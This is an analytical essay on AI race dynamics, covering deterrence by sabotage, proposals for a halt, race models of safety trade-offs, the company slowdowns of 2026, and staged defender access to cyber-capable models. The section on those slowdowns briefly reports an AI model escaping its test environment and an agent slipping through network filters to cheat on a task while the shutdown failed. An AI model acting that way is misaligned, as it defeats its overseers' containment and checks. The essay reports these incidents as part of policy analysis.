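In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that one state could get so far ahead, since the United States and China are only months apart. Oscar Delaney, a colleague, agrees. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a short lead into a huge one. David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fears that a recursion could finish within days or weeks, before anyone reacted, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give rivals months or years to react.

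A threat also deters only if its targets hear it and believe it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to follow each other's progress than the proposal assumes, so they might miss a real recursion or bomb a harmless project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence would probably be temporary, because better chips and methods will keep making AI development easier. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. Their point is fair, but a policy of sabotage gives governments more chances to act on a mistake.

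Barnett and Scher point out that this form of deterrence would require companies' security to be good enough to keep weights from terrorists and criminals (OC3 attackers in RAND's terms), but poor enough for rival states (OC5) to watch and damage the project. The better protection that RAND recommends against state theft would therefore weaken the deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this conflict, and advise states not to harden their projects so much that rivals see it as a drastic escalation.

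The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues make the more basic objection that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even then, because the state has to spend money on protection and may choose less risky methods. This reply is reasonable, but it replaces the claim that the threat deters states with the claim that sabotage may slow a determined state down.

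The proposal does little by itself to prevent misuse by smaller actors. *Superintelligence Strategy* says dangerous capabilities must stay with rational actors, and it relies on separate controls to keep them there. Sabotaging a company's data centre does not stop others from using a model whose weights the company has already published.

### Nobody should build it yet

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, want governments to build the technical and legal means to halt frontier AI development everywhere, and eventually to use them. They compare this plan with three alternatives: a US government project that tries to gain control of AI worldwide, light regulation of private companies, and mutual threats of sabotage.

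| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as high only under light regulation, which they consider closest to the present situation and likely to lead to the open release of very capable models. This suggests that for attacks by terrorists and criminals, it matters less who is first than whether the first holder, or anyone else, keeps the capability from spreading. But by "misuse" they mainly mean harm by malicious or incautious groups, and they rate tyranny separately. Under the wider definition used here, which includes harm by governments, the national project no longer looks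 safe from misuse. They also judge each plan on the assumption that it works, and admit that a halt would be difficult to achieve.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes stopping dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Negotiators would have to decide what to ban. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its development limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Even a perfectly enforced treaty of this kind would leave existing models in circulation, including those that can already hack.

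Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, would have America pause at once to show China that it was serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, America would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. The two sides largely agree that the lead is short, but they disagree about how much time safety requires and whether China might accept a deal. If Lifland is right that safety requires many years, a year's lead for a careful company is worth much less.

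### What if obedient AI spreads?

All these positions worry about an actor getting too far ahead. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the AI safety researcher Seth Herd worries about what happens if nobody does. Suppose that researchers solve the technical problem of making AI do what its controllers want. The argument then has five premises:

1. The first AGIs will follow their controllers' orders, because this is probably easier than giving them good values, and because people who run AGI projects like power.
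2. If progress is fairly gradual, the first holder will find it hard to stop everyone else. Sabotage and worldwide monitoring could fail or start a nuclear war, and the holder may not dare to try.
3. AGI will therefore spread to more and more holders, and these systems will be able to improve themselves.
4. Whoever attacks first will probably win, by hiding, improving their AI in secret, and striking with weapons nobody has prepared for.
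5. The worst people will be the most willing to do this, since decent ones will hesitate to risk mass destruction.

The conclusion is extinction or permanent dictatorship, even though every AI system works exactly as its owner intended.

Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which each player does better by attacking whatever the others do, and nobody can punish the attacker later. That comparison may be too pessimistic, because many holders would presumably prefer peace to a dangerous war and would attack only if they expected to be attacked. Inspections could reassure these holders but wouldn't change the mind of one who simply wanted to rule the world. The more holders there are, the more likely it is that at least one is like that.

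Kirk-Giannini discusses a similar argument by another philosopher, Yum, that aligning AI would probably make the world less safe because malicious people could then use it. Kirk-Giannini shares many of these concerns, but notes that the method Yum criticises was originally defended as a way to make losing control of AI less likely. A method can do that and still increase misuse, so both claims could be true.

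### Does attack beat defence?

Herd's fourth premise carries most of the weight, as a small calculation shows. Let *n* be the number of holders, *p* the chance that any one of them attacks in a given year, and *q* the chance that an attack succeeds. If the holders act independently, then over *t* years:

chance of at least one successful attack = 1 − (1 − p × q)^(n × t)

The table uses an invented 1% yearly chance that each holder attacks, over ten years.

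| | Every attack succeeds | One attack in 20 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 holders | 39% | 2% |
| 50 holders | 99% | 22% |

With 50 holders, a disaster is almost certain if attack always wins and fairly unlikely if defence usually wins. Limiting the number of holders to five also greatly reduces the risk. Herd came to a similar view after discussing the post and thinks a few government-controlled systems might coexist for a time, though not indefinitely.

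One reader of the post replied that few fields favour attackers as heavily as Herd assumes, and said biotechnology comes closest. That seems right about the present. In hacking, for example, a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it for everyone. But Herd's post also quotes a subtler version of the argument by Eli Tyre, which holds if even one method of attack takes few resources or is hard to detect, and also favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side. Attackers will look for such a method, so defences that work in most fields may still fail.

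Hiding an AI project would be harder than Herd suggests, at least with current technology. Hendrycks and Khoja describe frontier data centres as too large and hot to put underground easily. A secret project would also probably start with much less compute than the open ones. If it began with 1% as much and doubled its compute every six months, while the others doubled theirs every year, it would need more than six and a half years to catch up. It would have to stay hidden that whole time. An efficiency breakthrough or robots that build factories without people could shorten the wait. Herd expects such robots fairly soon, but the argument is much weaker until they exist.

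Another reader found a tension between the second and fourth premises. If the first attack wins, the first holder could use the same advantage to stop everyone else. If the first holder is too weak to do that, a later attacker may also be too weak to win. Herd replied that an attack might be feasible but bloody, so decent holders would put it off but a ruthless one would not. The argument then holds only for a fairly narrow range of capabilities, those strong enough to defeat everyone but too destructive for most holders to use.

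The exchange changed Herd's position. In an addition to the post, Herd writes that the first groups with AGI will probably try to stop others from getting it, even at some risk, and hopes they will do so by declaring a worldwide moratorium and sharing the benefits. A later comment in *Seth Herd's Shortform* suggests that the US government might work with China to slow the spread of AGI. If so, the character of the first holder becomes very important, because that holder decides whether anyone else gets AGI.

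### The American nuclear monopoly

The best-known case of a state holding a decisive weapon alone is the United States with the atomic bomb. It first tested one on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union first tested one on 29 August 1949.

American officials disagreed about how long their nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, spoke of up to 20 years. The scientific advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four. Bush and Conant were right, but the government was still surprised. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, and it repeated that estimate in September, after the Soviets had tested one. Whoever gets a capability first can easily overestimate their lead, even with a large intelligence service and only one serious rival to watch.

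Espionage shortened the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely copied it. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. It would probably have saved more if the Soviets hadn't been short of uranium. Similarly, a state that steals AI training methods today may still lack the chips to use them.

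The United States used the atomic bomb three weeks after the first test and again three days later, killing more than 100,000 people, and has not used it since. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have handed control of atomic energy to an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Bertrand Russell and others suggested threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept. The United States didn't follow that advice, and its monopoly on the bomb didn't prevent the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948.

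Some of this restraint was moral, but the monopoly also gave the United States only a limited advantage. It had about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and Soviet troops could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of western Europe. The case is some evidence that a democratic monopolist may hold back in peacetime. It is weaker evidence of how a monopolist with unlimited weapons and nothing to fear from retaliation would act, and it provides very little evidence about an authoritarian one.

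AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that make the comparison less reassuring. An AI system can help design its successor, so a lead in AI could grow by itself, as a nuclear lead did not. A thief can get a whole model by copying its weights, but nobody can copy plutonium. Public disapproval would restrain a government less, because it could hack a rival for months without anyone noticing but couldn't drop an atomic bomb secretly. Private companies own the leading AI models and sell access to them every day, whereas the American government owned its bombs.

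Governments also had more time to adjust to nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that mutual deterrence took deliberate work, culminating in a 1972 treaty that limited defences against missiles. The treaty came 23 years after the US nuclear monopoly ended. If AI capabilities keep spreading within months, governments will have to negotiate much faster or manage without an agreement.

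### When the order matters

Being first gives an actor little power if others catch up quickly and defenders can use the time before they do. For example, if open-weight models match a new hacking system after five months, and defenders need three months to fix the flaws it finds, a careful first holder can remove most of the danger. A hostile first holder has five months to do damage that could be serious but would probably not be permanent.

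A short lead matters more if AI speeds up its own improvement. With training efficiency doubling every eight months, a four-month lead is a 1.4-fold advantage. If AI made this progress ten times faster, the same lead would be a 32-fold advantage, and a follower who stayed four months behind could go from being nearly the leader's equal to having no chance against it. Even a threefold speedup would raise the advantage to 2.8-fold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reported in September that progress had been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

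Even without such acceleration, the order matters if the capability can disable rivals. If the first holder can shut down other countries' data centres, it can stop them from ever catching up. It may also have to decide quickly whether to do so, because the next holder could do the same to it.

For many misusers, being first hardly matters. A terrorist who needs help making a virus gains nothing from having the model before anyone else. He cares only about whether the model is good enough to help and whether the authorities have prepared. In such cases, analysts should focus on when the capability reaches the public and what defenders do before then, regardless of which company or country developed it.

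Governments may not know whether a rival's lead will last. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about China reaching AGI before the United States, participants wanted a way to judge this quickly. Whether they thought the advantage would last affected how seriously they considered responses that could help American AI development but make a crisis more dangerous. A government that wrongly thought a rival's lead was permanent might attack when it could have caught up within a few months.

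## How competition to be first affects caution

Competition can make a company less cautious, although the comparison of first holders treated caution as a fixed trait. A company that fears losing may cut its testing short or release a model before the safeguards work. Even if nobody changes their behaviour, developers that skip precautions save time and are more likely to finish first. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) puts it, "Those prepared to throw safety out the window may get to ASI first" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). An analyst considering a scenario in which the second-place company finishes first therefore has to ask whether it skipped precautions to do so.

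### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of teams | 2 or more |
| c | A team's skill at building AI | 0 to µ |
| s | The safety precautions a team chooses | 0 (none) to 1 (complete) |
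| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success | 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster) |
| µ | How much skill matters compared with risk-taking | Above 0 |

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

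Suppose one team has a skill of 0.6 and chooses a safety level of 0.9, so it scores −0.3. Another has a skill of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.7, so it scores −0.2. The second team wins although it is less skilled, and the chance of disaster is 30% instead of 10%.

Armstrong and colleagues were thinking of an AI that its makers fail to control. But precautions against misuse, such as building filters and guarding the weights, also take time and staff, so companies face the same trade-off between speed and caution.

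### Two teams that know each other's skill

The model is easiest to follow with two teams that know how skilled they both are. Δ is the difference in their skill, and s is the level of safety the leader chooses.

To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. The two options are equally good when:

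s − Δ = s(1 − e), which simplifies to s = Δ ÷ e

The leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which is the result Armstrong and colleagues give. If it chose more, the runner-up would gain by overtaking, and if it chose less, it would be taking a needless risk. The table shows the chance of disaster for several leads.

| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
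|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up could overtake only by dropping its own safety level below 0.3. That would give it at most a 30% chance of success, which is worth no more to it than the leader's 60% chance, because it values the leader's success half as much as its own. At enmity 1, the leader's success is worth nothing to the runner-up, so it would overtake at almost any risk, and the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead.

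This model measures a lead in units of precaution, not months. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can take 0.3 units more precaution than the runner-up and still tie. To apply the formula to real companies, an analyst would have to know how much time each precaution takes, and nobody has measured that well.

### More teams, more enmity and more information

With more than two teams, or less knowledge, the model gives an average risk over all the skill levels the teams might have. The next table uses the paper's formulas with µ set to 2, so skill can vary twice as much as safety.

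| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams never makes the outcome safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer in skill. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the average lead with n teams is µ ÷ (n + 1). If µ is 2, the lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. The exception to more teams being worse is when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

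Surprisingly, information tends to increase the danger. A team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it in front, and the leader then has to respond. A team that doesn't know its position has less reason to gamble. But ignorance of rivals isn't always safer. With two teams, µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own skill and 42% if both know everything.

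### What changes in later models

These results depend on strong assumptions. The teams choose their safety levels once and can't respond to what others do later, and only the winner's precautions count. The second assumption might be reasonable for an AI that takes over the world, but it doesn't suit misuse, because a runner-up that publishes an unsafe model can undo much of the benefit of the winner's precautions.

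Several later models replace the single choice with many rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), companies that skip precautions in a round avoid their cost and move faster, but bear the risk themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) extends this game to varied networks of competitors. Bearing the risk gives a company a selfish reason to be careful, but that reason is much weaker for misuse, because most of the victims are strangers.

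*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) used a game of this kind to compare people with AI language models. A company that skipped precautions advanced 1.5 steps a round instead of 1. It earned 2.4 if its rival was careful and 2.0 if not, while a careful company earned 1.0 and 0.6 in the same two cases. Only the growing risk of a setback at the end discouraged recklessness. The people's strategies varied more than the language models' strategies, which were extreme. Analysts probably shouldn't expect every company under the same pressure to behave as a single equilibrium predicts, or use AI players to simulate companies.

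Letting companies slow down together makes the biggest difference. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose a speed from zero (a pause) to one (the maximum). Safety knowledge improves over time, and moving ahead of it risks a catastrophe. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, racing and slowing down together are both stable, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster progress on safety makes a joint slowdown easier to sustain but doesn't rule out a race.

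Information can also help in such a setting. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms of this kind and found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The apparent contradiction with Armstrong and colleagues comes from the different set-ups. In a single contest, knowing a rival's position mainly helps a team decide how much risk to take. Firms trying to keep to a shared pace also need to know that nobody is cheating. The AI industry looks more like the second situation, because companies observe and respond to each other every month, but a company that expected to win outright within weeks would be in a single contest.

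*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also separates three causes of haste: companies give less weight to the distant future, they endanger others as well as themselves, and a rival might take the prize. Merging all the companies would mainly address the third. A less drastic way to reduce it is a *windfall clause*, a promise to share any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds this clause to the original model. Sharing the profits makes losing the race less bad, so it works much like reducing enmity.

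### The slowdowns of 2026

If companies' caution depended only on the factors in these models, a company only a few months ahead would take few precautions unless it expected its rivals to slow down too. In the second half of 2026, the leading American companies did slow down, or said they would.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The Beijing News article *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (罗, 2026) reported that the company stopped work on its newest models again in September. An AI agent had found a gap in the network filters and used an outside chatbot to cheat on a task. The alarm went off within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took two and a half hours to stop the training run.

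Between those two pauses, on 12 September, the four biggest companies endorsed slower AI development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei had called for it that day, citing the acceleration of AI research and the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Altman said slowing down would have a downside but be worth it (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but thought the details needed work (Hindustan Times, 2026, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). The White House objected, according to Goertzel (2026, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*).

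This sequence fits the models with many rounds better than the original model. A visible accident made the shared danger harder to ignore, and each company had some reason to think the others would slow down too. But a company gives up almost nothing by making an endorsement, and all four companies are American or American-owned, so their agreement wouldn't restrain Moonshot or DeepSeek.

Anthropic took a more concrete step on 30 November, when it postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new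 frontier model to help improve later ones.

People disagree about how much the delay matters. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's simulation, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The six weeks refers to how much later one training run starts. Research continues in the meantime, so the run can presumably begin with better methods. If the simulation's estimate also holds for Anthropic's own progress, the company has given up very little of its lead.

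| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland's figures suggest that the waiting periods would have a larger effect than the delay. All these numbers come from a simulation with wide uncertainty, and from a group that has a reason to find smaller steps inadequate because it wants a full pause. The ranking is still plausible, because a waiting period applies to every new model and slows the process by which each model speeds up development of the next.

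OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down has competitive disadvantages, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

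Investors didn't seem to expect Anthropic to lose its position because of the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pre-training and would have used its computers for other work anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a trick. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic might be able to confirm whether the delay was real, if they are allowed to publish what they see.

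Delaying its sale of shares to the public would have been a more expensive test of Anthropic's caution. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, complained in September that Amodei wasn't worried enough to do so, and argued that the industry's conscience and its interests can't be aligned. The sale went ahead in November and raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). OpenAI put off its own share sale and cited unfinished safety work, according to the Beijing News, though it may have had other reasons too. On this evidence, leading companies will accept short delays, particularly when a rival has just had to stop, but none has yet shown that it would give up first place.

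### Can a safe leader afford to slow down?

People who want a careful company or country to lead argue that only a leader has time to spare. In the two-team formula, a bigger lead allows more safety, which supports their argument. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic with rough numbers, arguing that if developing AI quickly goes well 80% of the time in Anthropic's hands and 60% in anyone else's, Anthropic stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

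The conclusion changes if Anthropic's presence makes everyone hurry. Suppose staying in the race gives Anthropic an even chance of winning. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 70%, compared with 60% if it drops out. But if the extra competition lowers the chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points whichever company wins, the overall chance falls to 60%, the same as if Anthropic had dropped out.

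Amodei accepts part of this objection, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but thinks Anthropic's influence on others' safety practices makes up for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic causes its rivals to copy both its precautions and its speed. Mowshowitz also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place. Leading therefore improves safety only through the extra influence that first place brings and whatever part of the lead the company uses for precautions.

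Critics of racing add that talk of a race can start one. This couldn't happen in a true prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever it expects the other to do. *Against racing to AGI* disputes the comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing is against a country's own interests and makes its opponents more likely to race. If so, the situation is closer to the intermediate case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where each side's choice between racing and pacing depends on what it expects the other to do, and a government that announces a race gives its rival a reason to expect one.

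Such talk can also raise enmity. Suppose a country starts with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 40%. Its leaders win support for chip controls and new data centres by warning that losing would be ruinous. If these measures double the lead to 0.6 but the warnings double enmity to 1, the chance of disaster is still 40%. If enmity doubles but the rival responds with a crash programme that keeps the lead at 0.3, the chance rises to 70%.

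Nobody has measured how much real warnings affect enmity between competitors, so their possible effect is a reason to treat the argument for a safe leader carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument. The argument is most convincing when the lead comes from better research or tighter security, and the leader commits in advance to using a definite part of that lead for safety work. It is least convincing when the leader stays ahead by skipping the precautions that were the reason for preferring it. An analyst should therefore rate a company's caution separately for a comfortable lead and a narrow one, and give more weight to delays that required a sacrifice than to published policies.

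## Giving defenders access before attackers

A company that gets a dangerous capability first can use part of its lead to help others defend themselves. Under *staged access*, the developer gives the capability to chosen defenders before releasing it more widely. The defenders can then look for weaknesses in their own systems while likely attackers still have only older tools. Staged access usually only delays when attackers get the capability, so its value depends on what the defenders finish before then.

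The developer has to settle who qualifies, how long they have the capability to themselves, how closely to monitor them, and who makes these decisions. The table includes the choices Anthropic made for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

| Choice | One option | Another option | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | A few organisations whose software many others depend on | Any security professional who passes a check | 11 outside partners and over 40 other organisations |
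| For how long | A fixed number of weeks | Until defenders have fixed most of what they find | No end date, with general release to wait for better safeguards |
| With what monitoring | Use through the developer's service, which can keep logs and close accounts | A copy of the weights, which the developer can't recall | Use through Anthropic's service and three cloud platforms |
| Who decides | The developer | A government or an independent body | Anthropic, which briefed US officials first |

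These choices affect one another. A small group is easier to watch but leaves most of the world's software unexamined. A long exclusive period allows time for repairs but also gives the group's members a longer advantage over their competitors.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that the company's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It gave access to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation, and to at least 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

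Some of the flaws were old, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, was more specific, saying in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in "something like six months". That was a good forecast, since the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by September.

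### Why finding flaws was not enough

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand software flaws of high or critical severity. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that several partners were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were serious. Checking, reporting and fixing flaws had replaced finding them as the slow part of the work.

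The figures for open-source software show this best. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, separately from its partners' work.

| Stage reached by 22 May | Serious flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Found, by Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The stages overlap a little, because Anthropic sent maintainers some unchecked reports when they asked for them. But only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch, and the reported flaws were a small fraction of those the model had found.

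Each stage takes skilled people. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check that no fix already exists and write a report. The maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to design a fix that doesn't break anything else. They were already dealing with an overwhelming number of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

The shortfall was partly due to timing. Researchers usually give maintainers 90 days before they publish a flaw, and that period had barely begun for many of these. Anthropic may also have missed some fixes that maintainers didn't announce. But it accepted that the delay was a real problem. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. At that rate, a small team patching one flaw at a time would need 40 weeks to deal with 20 reports, which is longer than open-weight models have recently taken to catch up.

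Companies can fix flaws faster in code they own. Anthropic's business customers fixed over 2,100 in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model, mostly because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

A patch protects only the people who install it. Publishing one also lets attackers study the change to work out the flaw, as GLM 5.3 did with Firefox. GitLab, a platform for storing and sharing code, patched a critical flaw on 17 August 2026, and attackers were exploiting it about two days later, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*. Preparation time should therefore last until most users have installed the fix, which may be long after someone finds the flaw.

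### Was Mythos exceptional?

Staged access makes the most sense if the new model can do things that attackers' existing tools can't. Some security specialists doubted that Mythos Preview could, and Bruce Schneier called the announcement a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives a mixed answer to its title question, because finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack are separate skills. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend at building attacks (plausibly 3 to 13), compared with about three months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

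The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations began spending far more on finding flaws at the same time, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same ones. The security company AISLE says even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

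The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools. That conclusion is fair for curl, but the earlier tools may have left very little to find.

Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in this part of the work was mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. That is a substantial advantage because checking is the bottleneck. The doubts still weaken the case for restricting access, since attackers could have searched for flaws with models they already had. They also mean defenders outside the programme had less reason to wait for an invitation.

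### Comparable models and the disclosures of October 2026

By mid-May, outside tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview at finding bugs and building attacks, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Epoch AI later pointed out that some comparisons between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had used an early version of Mythos, and that Anthropic's partners had received a much stronger one. On 6 October, a few weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Anthropic expanded its scheme so that security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access.

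OpenAI ran a similar scheme called Patch the Planet, which gave open-source projects access to its restricted cyber models. In August it helped uncover two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of the websites whose language is known. The flaws could let an attacker take over a website's server without a password. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif found one of them using GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, found both independently.

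PHP's developers had known about one of the problems since an audit in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that they couldn't agree on a fix because each option risked breaking other software, and that nobody then knew how to turn the flaw into a full attack. Calif's report of 11 August made the danger clear, and the team made the fix its first priority. AI mainly helped by showing that a known weakness was exploitable, which fits Epoch AI's view of where the models had improved most.

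The group needed ten weeks to prepare the fix and kept it secret until two days before the release, when rumours appeared on social media. Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. Early on 21 October, according to the PHP Foundation, the software supplier Chainguard released the fix before the agreed time. Attackers could study it while everyone else was still waiting. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) says the process was in some ways a model of cooperation but broke down "at the moment of truth".

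Governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline that day while they installed the update, and Cloudflare saw attempted attacks. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get the patch. Some run versions of PHP that its developers no longer support. On 19 November PHP fixed another seven critical flaws, and one of the patches completed an October fix that hadn't fully worked (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

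Security staff called the month "Black October" because other break-ins, leaks and disclosures came around the same time. Yet on 22 October, Scribner (2026) reported in *Black October* that many organisations had so far avoided massive harm. OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the PHP flaws before attackers did, but nobody can be certain, because an attacker who had found them would have kept quiet. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the month had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

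### Would an open release in April have been fine?

A few weeks before the PHP disclosures, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. By the time he made this argument, GLM-5.3 had crossed the same capability threshold and its weights had been public for over a month, but little seemed to have changed. Lambert expected an open release to speed up existing trends in cybercrime without creating a new kind of disaster.

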